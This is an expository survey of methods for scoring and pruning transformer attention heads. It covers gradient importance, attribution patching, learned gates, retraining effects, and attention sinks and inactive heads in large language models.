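Write $o_h$ for the term that head $h$ adds to the residual stream, and multiply it by a gate $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the intact model. Removing the head moves the gate from 1 to 0. If the loss $\mathcal{L}$ were a straight line in $\xi_h$, its slope at 1 would give the exact effect:

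$$\mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 0) - \mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 1) \approx -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}$$

The gate affects the loss only through the term $\xi_h o_h$, so by the chain rule the slope equals the head's output times the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Michel and colleagues take the absolute value for each text $x$ and then average over texts:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \, o_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial o_h(x)} \right|$$

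They found the absolute value crucial, because without it a head's helpful effects on some texts would cancel its harmful effects on others. But with the absolute value, a head can have a high score even if removing it wouldn't change the model's average loss. For example, a head can score 1 if removing it raises the loss by 1 on half of all texts and lowers it by 1 on the other half.

Michel and colleagues also divide the scores in each layer by the square root of the sum of their squares, which removes differences in scale between layers. If the two heads in one layer score 4 and 3, and the two in another score 0.4 and 0.3, both pairs become 0.8 and 0.6. The head that scored 3 now ranks below the head that scored 0.4.

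In their experiments, pruning heads by this score worked better than pruning them by the effect of ablating each head alone. Researchers still use the score. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) tracks it through training, and *Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a measure of how widely each head spreads its attention.

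### When the loss is flat

The gradient shows only how the loss responds to a small change, and removing a head is a large one. Suppose the right word and its only rival would both score 0 without a certain head, which adds 10 to the right word's score. With the gate at $\xi$, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-10\xi})$. In the intact model, where $\xi = 1$, the loss is almost zero and its slope is about −0.00045. The gradient score therefore predicts that removing the head would raise the loss by 0.00045. In fact, the two words would then be tied and the loss would be $\ln 2$, or 0.69, about 1,500 times the predicted increase. The slope is small because the intact model already gives the right word a probability close to 1, but that probability depends entirely on the head.

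The same problem affects attribution patching. Activation patching replaces a head's output $o_h$ with its output $o_h'$ on another prompt, and attribution patching estimates the effect of this replacement as $(o_h' - o_h)^\top\, \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial o_h$. If $o_h'$ is zero, this estimate is the gradient score, apart from the sign and the averaging.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two common reasons why such estimates miss important components. One is a flat region, especially in the softmax. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to its queries and keys have almost no effect, but replacing them with those from another prompt may completely change where it attends. They therefore recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

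The other reason is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

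Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured these errors by comparing attribution patching with real patching in five families of models with up to 9 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores across heads ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, depending on the model and task. They used Kendall's measure, which usually gives lower values than the one above. In GPT-2 small, a head known to detect repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too low.

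Zhang and Wang add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for the curvature of the loss. This moved the misplaced head up to 12th place. But where the loss is flat, its curvature is usually small too. In the example of the two rival words, the extra term would raise the estimate only from 0.00045 to 0.0027. Their better variant moves from the old value to the new one in several steps and recomputes the slope and curvature at each step. With five steps, the error for the five most important components in GPT-2 small's name task fell from 18% to 3% of the range of true effects.

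### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's score for its chosen output token and works backwards through the network. At each step it divides a unit's relevance among that unit's inputs, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. If two heads add 6 and 2 to a number with a relevance of 1, they receive relevances of 0.75 and 0.25.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to translation models. In each layer, a few heads received far more relevance than the others, and most of these concentrated their attention on a single token. The clear exception was a first-layer head that attends to the rarest words in a sentence. It was the most relevant head in its layer, although its attention was usually spread out.

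Relevance describes how the model arrived at its output. It doesn't show what the model would have done without the head, so it is only indirect evidence of whether the head is dispensable. Such scores can still be useful for pruning. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) divides up the model's decision in a different way to rank heads, and pruning BERT in that order worked about as well as pruning by the gradient score.

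### Learned gates

Voita and colleagues also used training to choose which heads to keep. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$, which is the same for all sentences, and added a penalty for the number of nonzero gates. A penalty on the *size* of the gates would not work, because training could shrink a gate to 0.01 and multiply the head's value weights by 100 without changing the function the model computes.

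A count has no useful gradient, however. It stays the same as a gate shrinks from 1 to 0.001 and then drops suddenly at 0. Voita and colleagues therefore made each gate random and trained the probability that it is zero. Their gates follow the Hard Concrete distribution. To draw a gate, the computer takes a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{\ln u - \ln(1-u) + \phi_h}{\beta}\right), \qquad g_h = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, (1 + 2\epsilon)\, s - \epsilon)\big)$$

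Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, $\phi_h$ is the trainable parameter for head $h$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly $s$ tends towards 0 or 1. The second formula stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, then cuts off the excess. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, every $s$ below 0.083 gives a gate of exactly 0, and every $s$ above 0.917 gives exactly 1. The probability of a zero gate changes smoothly with $\phi_h$, so gradient descent can adjust it.

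The expected number of open gates replaces the count, and the full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda \sum_h \big(1 - P(g_h = 0 \mid \phi_h)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}$ is the ordinary translation loss and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Keeping a head open costs $\lambda$. Training therefore tends to close a gate if the model can adjust its other weights so that the translation loss rises by less than $\lambda$. Larger values of $\lambda$ generally leave fewer heads.

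Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model, added gates to the encoder (the part that processes the source sentence) and continued training. They froze the decoder, which generates the translation, so that it couldn't compensate for the pruned heads. Nearly all gates ended up fully open or fully closed.

Ablation and the gradient score hold the rest of the model fixed, whereas pruning during training lets the remaining heads adapt, so a surviving head may have acquired its function during the pruning. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) attributes some of the apparent disagreement between studies of head importance to this difference, and warns that the surviving heads need not resemble the original ones.

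### Choosing the number of heads in advance

With the count penalty, the number of remaining heads depends erratically on $\lambda$. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, found that raising $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of heads in BERT from 30 to 11, and that a higher $\lambda$ sometimes left more heads. Their alternative lets the user set the number of remaining heads, $K$, beforehand.

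Each head has a trainable weight $w_h$. At every training step, the method adds random noise to the weights and selects the $K$ heads with the highest totals, so heads with low weights are still selected occasionally. The noise has a Gumbel distribution, which makes the probability that a head ranks first proportional to $e^{w_h}$.

Selecting the highest total has no useful gradient either, so the method uses a softmax instead. For three heads with totals of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The method then lowers each head's total according to its share, and repeats the procedure until it has made $K$ soft selections. A head's gate is the sum of its shares, so the gates add up to $K$. During training, the method divides the totals by a "temperature" that falls towards zero, so the gates end up close to 0 or 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the first head in the example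 receives more than 99.99% of the first selection.

Li and colleagues also learned the head weights while keeping the model frozen, which allows a fair comparison with the gradient score. They left BERT with 24 of its 144 heads and tested it on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was above 70% with the learned selection and below 50% with the gradient score. Pruning by the gradient score therefore underestimated how many heads BERT could lose, even without retraining. A likely reason is that the learned method selects heads as a set, while the gradient method scores each head separately.

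### Do important heads have to stay?

Two studies from 2020 cast doubt on whether importance predicts which heads can be permanently removed from a model. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) pruned heads at random and then retrained the model. They retrained a translation model with 144 heads for 30 passes through the data and measured its translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. Removing 60% of the heads at random lowered the score by at most 0.15 points.

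They then compared pruning that spared the layers Voita and colleagues had found important with pruning that targeted those layers. The unpruned model scored 29.09 on English-to-Russian translation.

| Heads pruned | BLEU, important layers spared | BLEU, important layers targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

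Neither strategy was consistently better. However, the experiment doesn't test scores for individual heads, because "important" here refers only to a head's layer, and Budhraja and colleagues chose the heads within each layer at random. Location did sometimes matter. In BERT, removing heads from the middle layers did more damage than removing the same number from the top and bottom layers in 14 of 16 comparisons.

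Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) used individual scores in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. They trained BERT on nine language tasks, with five seeds each, and removed the heads and feed-forward layers with the lowest gradient scores for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. They called what remained the "good" subnetwork. For comparison, they built random subnetworks of the same size and "bad" ones drawn first from the discarded parts. Then they reset each subnetwork to BERT's original weights and trained it on the task again.

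After retraining, the random subnetworks mostly did as well as the good ones. The bad ones did worse, but their average score of 0.67 matched that of older recurrent networks. Comparing the good and bad subnetworks understates the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring parts, because the good subnetworks usually contained more than half of the model, so the bad ones had to include some of the same parts to reach the same size.

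Different seeds also led to different surviving heads. Agreement between the five runs ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prasanna and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of scores, since most heads score low and the model could lose any of them with about equal success. The variation between seeds is compatible with Huang's stable ranking, because Huang tested one set of weights on two samples of text, while Prasanna and colleagues compared models whose weights differed after training.

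When a model is not retrained, a good importance score does predict which heads it can lose. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* on 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to continue abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, with words or symbols in place of the letters. One score estimated how much patching a head's output into a scrambled prompt raised the probability of the right answer. Another measured how closely the head's outputs resembled the brain activity of people doing the same task.

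The two scores were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.017. Pinier and colleagues then set heads to zero in the order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads. The extra loss peaked at 43 percentage points for the patching score, with 12.5% of heads removed, and at 13 points for the brain score, with about a quarter removed.

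Different ways of measuring a head's causal effect agree much better. In Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the measured effects of patching and gradient estimates of those effects, far higher than Zhang and Wang's results for smaller models and other tasks would suggest. In *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025), the effects of patching a head's output and of patching only its attention scores had a correlation of 0.65 or 0.82, depending on the task format.

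A head with a recognisable attention pattern is not necessarily important. Pinier and colleagues found many heads that attend to the odd one out, such as the B in AAABAAA. Removing the 800 heads in Llama-3.1-70B that best fitted this pattern lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 heads at random typically lowered it to below 50%.

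## How many heads could early translation models and BERT lose?

In 2019, two research groups tested how many heads a trained transformer can lose. Michel and colleagues could remove only about 20% of the heads in a translation model before its quality suffered. Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads (79%) in another translation model, and quality hardly changed. Most of the difference arises because Voita and colleagues kept training the model as they removed heads, while Michel and colleagues left the remaining weights unchanged.

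Both groups' translation models follow the original transformer design, which has three kinds of attention layer. Encoder heads attend within the source sentence, and decoder heads attend within the part of the translation written so far. Encoder-decoder heads let the decoder attend to the source sentence. The models have six layers of each kind, 18 in total.

### Removing heads from a finished model

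Michel and colleagues tested an English-to-French model with 16 heads in each attention layer, 288 in all, and a version of BERT trained for MNLI. They first removed one head at a time by zero ablation.

Removing a single head changed the translation score significantly (p < 0.01) for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and four of those removals raised it. The full model scored 36.05 BLEU, and removing one head changed that by between −0.53 and +0.24 points. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 96 tests at this threshold, so most of the eight effects are probably real.

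These results don't show that the other 88 heads do nothing, because each of the 96 results holds only while the remaining 95 heads are in place. The 96 changes add up to about +2.6 BLEU, so if the effects of removing heads were additive, a model without any encoder attention would translate better than the full model. But when Michel and colleagues removed 80% of the encoder heads together, the score fell to around 30.

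Michel and colleagues then deleted all heads but one from a single layer and left the other layers intact. They tried keeping each head in turn, and the table gives the change in BLEU with the best one.

| Kind of attention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | −1.31 | −0.16 | +0.12 | −0.15 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| Decoder | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.17 | −0.04 | +0.24 |
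| Encoder-decoder | +0.24 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −1.55 | −13.56 |

In the translation model, most layers could be reduced to one head with little loss, but doing so in the last encoder-decoder layer lowered the score by 13.56 points, more than a third of the full model's score. In BERT, reducing any one layer to a single head lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

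These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Michel and colleagues chose and scored the best head on the same test set. When they chose the head on one set of texts and tested it on another, half of the translation model's 18 layers got significantly worse, and the loss in the last encoder-decoder layer grew to 18.89 points. BERT's layers still showed no significant change.

That one layer needs so many heads because it is the last point at which the decoder can attend to the source sentence, and a single head supplies only one weighted average of the source for each word of the translation. Some of the damage may also come from the method, since setting 15 heads to zero deletes any constant output they had, and the rest of the model was not retrained to compensate.

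To prune heads across the whole model, Michel and colleagues ranked them all by the gradient score and deleted them in steps of 10%. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT about 40%, without noticeable damage. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. BERT's limit depended on the task, and was about 50% for judging whether a sentence is grammatical and for recognising paraphrases, and 60% for telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

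Translation again depended most on the encoder-decoder heads. Removing more than 60% of them ruined the translations, whereas the model still produced reasonable translations after losing 80% of the self-attention heads in either the encoder or the decoder.

So most heads can be removed individually with little harm, but removing most of them together damages the model. Several heads may supply the same information, so that the model needs only one of them. Or each removal may do a little harm that becomes serious only as it accumulates. The pruning curves are consistent with both explanations.

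BERT can spare fewer heads when it also loses feed-forward layers, because it then relies more on its heads. Prasanna and colleagues pruned BERT for as long as it kept 90% of its performance. They were left with 22% of the heads when they removed only heads, and 49% when they removed feed-forward layers as well.

### What the heads in a translation encoder attend to

Voita and colleagues studied how many heads are important and what those heads do. They trained smaller models, with 8 heads per layer, to translate from English into Russian, German and French. They used data from WMT, an annual translation competition, and for Russian also from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles. They examined the attention patterns of the heads that scored highest in relevance propagation and defined three roles for these heads.

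A head is positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was always the previous or next token.

A head is syntactic if it connects words that stand in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. Voita and colleagues labelled these relations in a large number of sentences with an automatic parser, then counted how often a head's largest weight went from one word of the pair to the other. Such counts can mislead because related words are often a typical distance apart, so a head that always attended to the previous token would sometimes find the right word by luck. Voita and colleagues therefore counted a head as syntactic only if it was at least 10% more accurate than a baseline that always picks the most common distance for the relation.

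The table shows the accuracy of the best head for each relation in the English-to-Russian models, in percent.

| Attention from → to | WMT: best head | WMT: baseline | Subtitles: best head | Subtitles: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb → subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| subject → verb | 52 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| verb → object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| object → verb | 73 | 41 | 84 | 46 |
| noun → adjective | 74 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
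| adjective → noun | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| verb → adverb | 48 | 46 | 38 | 33 |
| adverb → verb | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

The evidence for syntactic heads is good for subjects and objects but weak for adjectives and adverbs. English adjectives usually stand right before their noun, so a purely positional head finds most of them. Several heads often tracked the same relation, which suggests some overlap.

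For verbs and their subjects, the best head beat the baseline by 32 points in the subtitle model but by only 10 in the WMT model. Voita and colleagues suspect that the difference has to do with grammatical person. In the subtitles, 53% of subjects are in the first or second person ("I", "you"), compared with 9% in the WMT data, so a model that has to choose Russian verb forms needs to attend to the subject more often. They did not test this explanation.

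In each model, a single head in the first layer has the third role, attending to the rarest words in a sentence. Voita and colleagues tested this head on sentences containing at least one word outside the 500 most common. In the subtitle model, its largest attention weight fell on the rarest token in 66% of these sentences and on one of the two rarest in 83%. In the WMT models, the largest weight fell on one of the two rarest tokens in more than half of cases.

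All three definitions are based only on where a head attends, so two heads that both count as "positional" could write quite different information about the neighbouring word.

### Pruning while training continues

Voita and colleagues tested whether the remaining heads matter by applying their trainable gates to the encoder heads of the English-to-Russian models. On WMT, a model with 10 of its 48 encoder heads stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On the subtitles, a model with only 4 encoder heads stayed within 0.25 BLEU. The encoder has six layers, so at least two of that model's encoder layers had no attention heads.

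Pruning removed the specialised heads last. When the subtitle model had 17 encoder heads left, those heads still covered every role that Voita and colleagues had identified. They concluded that translation quality depends mostly on a small number of specialised heads.

However, a role can survive pruning without staying in the same head. Voita and colleagues classified the heads again in each pruned model and found that, in the smaller models, some positional heads had begun to track grammatical relations as well. One head now did work that the full model had divided among several.

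When Voita and colleagues put gates on the heads in all three kinds of attention, training removed encoder heads first and tended to keep encoder-decoder heads longest. The surviving encoder-decoder heads were mostly in the decoder's upper layers. Both findings agree with Michel and colleagues' results, although the two groups used different methods to choose which heads to remove.

Behnke and Heafield could not reproduce such heavy pruning in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*. They ran Voita and colleagues' code on English-to-German translation, and the model lost 0.3 BLEU with 22% of its heads removed, 2.0 with 53% and 4.3 with 67%. Longer training and other learning rates did not help.

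The language pair is unlikely to be the reason, since *Plug-in, Trainable Gate for Streamlining Arbitrary Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an English-to-German model with a different kind of gate kept only 38% of its heads and lost 0.18 BLEU. *Efficient Inference For Neural Machine Translation* (2020) applied the same kind of penalty as Voita and colleagues to a model with 12 encoder layers. The encoder went from 96 heads to 22, and the score fell from 29.2 to 29.0. More than one group has therefore pruned heads successfully with gates, but the outcome seems to depend on details of the training.

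### Why the two results are compatible

The 20% and 79% figures differ partly because they count different sets of heads. The 79% covers only encoder heads, which can be removed with the least harm. When Voita and colleagues pruned all three kinds of attention, they could remove 86 of 144 heads, or 60%, with a loss of 0.24 BLEU.

Retraining accounts for most of the rest. Suppose one head attends to the previous word and another attends from each verb to its subject, and the model needs both. Deleting the second head from the trained model removes the information about subjects, and nothing replaces it. But if training continues while a penalty pushes the second head's gate towards zero, the first head can learn to attend from each verb to its subject and from every other word to the previous word. The model then works with one head, even though it originally needed both.

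Michel and colleagues thus measured whether a model can do without certain heads, while Voita and colleagues measured whether it can *learn* to do without them. Only the first measures dispensability in the strict sense. In the second, the remaining heads can take over the functions of the deleted ones, so the result is weaker evidence of what the deleted heads did before.

Budhraja and colleagues' results suggest that retraining can repair much of the damage from removing heads. In their most extreme test, they kept one randomly chosen head in each of a translation model's 18 attention layers and retrained the model. The score fell from 29.09 to 27.47 for Russian and from 27.95 to 26.92 for German. Without retraining, Michel and colleagues lost 13.56 points by reducing just one layer to its best head. The two groups used models of different sizes, but that can hardly explain such a large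 difference.

BERT recovered in a similar way. After Budhraja and colleagues removed a random half of its heads and retrained it, its accuracy on MNLI was 83.0%, compared with 83.7% for the full model. With 90% of the heads removed, accuracy was still 75.1%. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%.

Budhraja and colleagues also looked for heads that had taken over the functions of the removed ones. They measured how much each remaining head's weights had changed during retraining and found that the changes were spread about evenly across the model. This is a crude measure, because a small change to a head's query matrix could give it a new function.

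### Does a model need many heads only while it trains?

Voita and colleagues tested whether training a model with few heads from the start works as well as pruning. For each pruned model, on both the WMT and the subtitle data, they trained a model from random weights with the same number of heads in each layer. On WMT, with 26 of 144 heads left, the pruned model scored 28.90 and the model trained from scratch scored 28.41. The pruned models also scored higher in the six other comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.50 points.

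People often take such results to mean that transformers need many heads to train but few to run. Michel and colleagues described their own findings in much the same way, saying that sixteen heads are better than one during training but that many end up redundant. Does the comparison support this reading?

Budhraja and colleagues matched their head counts to those of Voita and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison. Both groups used the same basic design and the same amount of English-to-Russian data, and both started from a fully trained model with 144 heads, but Budhraja and colleagues chose the surviving heads at random. In the models compared here, both groups kept the same number of encoder heads, but the numbers of decoder and encoder-decoder heads are swapped. The table gives the change in BLEU on WMT data relative to each group's full model.

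| Heads left (of 144) | Voita: pruned with gates | Voita: trained from scratch | Budhraja: pruned at random, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 58 | −0.24 | −0.65 | −0.61 |
| 36 | −0.54 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| 26 | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.85 |

The advantage seems to come from which heads survive, since the randomly pruned models were also trained with many heads but didn't have it. They beat the models trained from scratch in only one case, by a negligible 0.04 points, and did clearly worse with 26 heads. The comparison is rough because the two research groups trained their models separately, and the random models had a different distribution of heads over layers and, in every row but the first, fewer encoder-decoder heads. With other splits of the same totals, Budhraja and colleagues' models lost as little as 0.31 points at 58 heads and 1.26 at 26. Their scores also varied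 by about 0.2 BLEU between random choices of heads.

Pruning also works better when it starts from a trained model. In preliminary experiments, Voita and colleagues started with an untrained model that had all its heads and applied the penalty from the beginning of training. This model scored 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU lower than one pruned after training. Models trained from scratch with few heads fell short by about the same margin. A pruned model benefits from its earlier training, and starting with many heads doesn't replace that training.

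Behnke and Heafield's own method helps separate these factors. They trained a small English-to-German model with 48 encoder heads for 25,000 steps and saved its weights. Then they trained it for another 15,000 steps, deleted the three heads whose attention was least concentrated on single words, and reset the others to the saved weights. They repeated this cycle until few heads were left, then trained the reduced model to the end.

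After 13 cycles, the model had 9 encoder heads and scored 36.9 BLEU, against 37.2 for the full model. A model with the same layout but new random weights reached 36.6. At other sizes, the pruned model beat the one with new weights by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The surviving heads were trained with the full set for only 25,000 steps, then without it for 400,000. A large set of heads therefore seems useful mainly for selecting good ones, and the selection can happen early in training.

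Behnke and Heafield explain this with the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that some parts of a network happen to start with random weights from which they learn well. A network with more heads is more likely to contain such parts.

"Need" is a strong word for effects of this size. Behnke and Heafield also trained large English-to-German models from scratch with different numbers of heads of the same width. The average score was 30.1 with 16 heads per layer, 30.4 with 8, 29.8 with 4 and 29.5 with 2, a drop of 0.6 points from 16 heads to 2. In the original transformer paper, a model with one head per layer scored almost 1 point lower than a model of the same size with eight.

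The heads do not have to work in parallel, either. Liu, Liu and Han (2021), in *Multi-head or Single-head?*, compared a model with 24 layers of 16 heads to one with 384 layers of a single head, with the same total number of heads and roughly the same size. Very deep networks are hard to train, and Liu and colleagues think the main benefit of multiple heads is that they allow a shallower network, which trains more stably. Once they had stabilised the training, the 384-layer model performed better. This weakens the case that a *layer* needs many heads, but it doesn't show whether a model could manage with fewer heads overall.

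### Are the specialised heads the ones that matter?

Voita and colleagues concluded from translation models that specialised heads contribute most to performance. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, tested this conclusion on a model that summarises news articles. They studied 64 heads, 32 in the encoder and 32 that connect the decoder to the article, and looked for heads that favour neighbouring words, particular parts of speech, or names.

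They found at least eleven heads that focus on the current word or its neighbours, and one decoder head that seemed to focus on places. In an article about pests in British cities, for example, it picked out names such as Birmingham and Newcastle. One would expect such a head to be useful for summarising news.

Yet removing any single head made no significant difference to the summaries' ROUGE scores, which measure overlap with summaries written by people. The only exception was a head that the designers had explicitly trained to copy words from the article. Baan and colleagues tested this on 1,000 summaries, so they may have missed small effects.

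They then pruned the model with Voita and colleagues' gates, which removed 34 of its 64 heads and lowered its score only slightly, from 38.76 to 38.67. Pruning removed the place-name head but kept all the positional heads, which made up almost half of those remaining. A second model, which differed only in its seed, never developed a place-name head and scored 38.81.

So a model does not necessarily depend on a head whose role people can recognise. Voita and colleagues were right about the positional heads, but the model could do without the place-name head, which was at least as easy to interpret.

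After pruning, Baan and colleagues again removed heads one at a time. Removing any one of six heads now significantly reduced performance, and most of the six were positional. The same test on the full model had made the positional heads look unimportant, probably because other heads could compensate when one was removed. Choosing which heads to prune by single ablations of the full model would therefore have discarded heads that the pruned model depended on.

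Baan and colleagues also trained a version in which most heads gave exactly zero attention to most words. Its heads were more specialised, and nine of them now mattered individually, but the model could still lose 43 of its 64 heads, more than the ordinary model could. One of the remaining encoder heads attended almost exclusively to the word "the", a pattern with no obvious use in summarising an article.

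An attention pattern can even be irrelevant to the task. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* describes small models trained to copy a sequence of brackets. In one model, some layers attended mainly to closing brackets or to brackets of one type, which looks meaningful but doesn't help with copying. The model could solve the task without attention, because the residual stream already carries each token to the output.

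The same paper contrasts Voita and colleagues' results with a 2019 study of BERT by Kovaleva and colleagues, who disabled heads without retraining. On most tasks, the most important head in each layer had no pattern they could interpret. Retraining may again explain the disagreement, because training a model with only ten heads pushes each one towards a clear and useful function, a pressure that is absent in a model with 144 heads.

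### Small models and single tasks

The models in the 2019 studies had at most 288 heads, and the share they could safely lose differed widely. Voita and colleagues' encoder needed 10 heads for the long sentences in the WMT data but only 4 for subtitles, which are about a third as long. Michel and colleagues could remove at most 40% to 60% of BERT's heads, depending on the task. Because these percentages vary so much with the text and the task, they shouldn't be expected to hold for other kinds of model.

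The ranking of heads was more robust, at least within a task. Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head ablations on a second set of texts for each model, using Reddit comments instead of news for translation and sentence pairs from other genres for BERT. The effects of removing each head had a correlation above 0.5 between the two sets of texts, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same in both.

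A test on a single task is a better measure of whether a head is necessary in a translation model than in a language model. A translation model only translates, so if its translations stay good without a head, it doesn't need that head. BERT, however, learned from general text before Michel and colleagues trained it for one task, so a head that is useless for comparing two sentences may have been useful for something else.

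Larger models already provide some evidence of this. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) pruned GPT-2-XL, which has 1,200 heads, and two models from the Pythia family. Which heads were redundant depended on whether the gates were trained on encyclopedia articles or on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Pruning the same number of heads at random lowered GPT-2-XL's accuracy on LAMBADA from 61% to 20%.

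Even for translation, removing a specialised head may barely change the average score. Suppose a head matters in only 1% of sentences, and removing it lowers their score by 15 BLEU points. The average would fall by roughly 0.15 points, the same loss that Voita and colleagues accepted when they removed 38 heads.

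## How many heads do little in current large language models?

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, about seven times as many as BERT-base. On most texts, many of them attend most to one token that carries almost no information. The number of these heads that researchers can remove without much harm depends on how they select the heads, and even more on how they test the model afterwards.

### Why attention collects on the first token

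The softmax produces weights that sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. Suppose a head attends from verbs to their objects. A comma has no object, so in most trained language models the head's attention there goes to the first token, which is usually just a marker for the beginning of the text. A token that receives much attention for this reason is called an *attention sink*. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

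Attention to the sink usually has little effect because the value vector there is close to zero. Number the first token 0 and set $v_0 \approx 0$. A head's result at position $i$ is then

$$r_i = \sum_{j \ge 0} A_{ij}\, v_j \;\approx\; (1 - A_{i0}) \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i0}}\, v_j$$

The sum on the right is the result the head would produce if the first token were absent. The sink multiplies this result by $1 - A_{i0}$, so it acts as what *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) calls an "implicit gate". If the first token has an attention score of 8 and 99 other tokens each have a score of 0, the first token receives 97% of the weight, and the head writes only 3% of what it would write without that token.

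If the softmax causes the sink, a head that has another way to output nothing shouldn't need a sink. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a test in which a learned gate scales each head's output by a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. In a model trained with such gates, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

The first token is a convenient sink because the causal mask makes it the only token that every position can attend to (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025). *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that models trained without the marker still developed a slightly weaker sink on whatever token came first. But in models that always had the marker during training, the sink disappeared when the marker was missing.

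A model can depend on the sink token even if it doesn't need the heads that attend to it. Xiao and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, found that a model's performance collapses if it drops the first few tokens from memory while processing a long text. This fits the formula, because without the sink all those heads add their output at full strength.

### Attending to the sink is not the same as writing little

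A head that looks idle from its attention weights can still write more than one that doesn't. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to the first token, whose value vector is zero, and 5% to a name whose value vector has length 40. Its result has length 2. A second head gives no attention to the first token and spreads its attention over words whose value vectors all have length 0.5. Its result can't be longer than 0.5, so the first head writes at least four times as much.

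Averages over a text can also mislead, because a head that attends to the sink at 99 positions and copies a crucial name at the hundredth still has a very high average sink weight. The sink's value is not always negligible either. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink carries global information that affects the output.

### Which heads can a model do without on a given input?

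Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of detecting inactive heads. They started from six quantities:

| Quantity | Possible sign of inactivity |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | High |
| Average entropy of the attention weights (how widely they spread) | Low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Small |
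| Average length of all value vectors | Small |
| Length of the head's result at the last token | Small |
| Average length of the head's result | Small |

They used each quantity both as it is and divided by its average over the heads in the same layer, which gives 12 scores.

They tested the scores on 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. For each input, they computed a score for every head, zeroed the outputs of heads whose scores were past a threshold, and recorded the model's answer. The main test was MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tried several thresholds, up to one at which about 30% of heads counted as inactive, and looked for the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

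This share averaged 4.6% when heads were scored by their attention to the first token. It averaged 12.2% when the best of the other scores was used for each model, ranging from 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20.6% for a version of OLMo-2-7B. The average length of a head's output, relative to its layer, was the best score for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three for 13.

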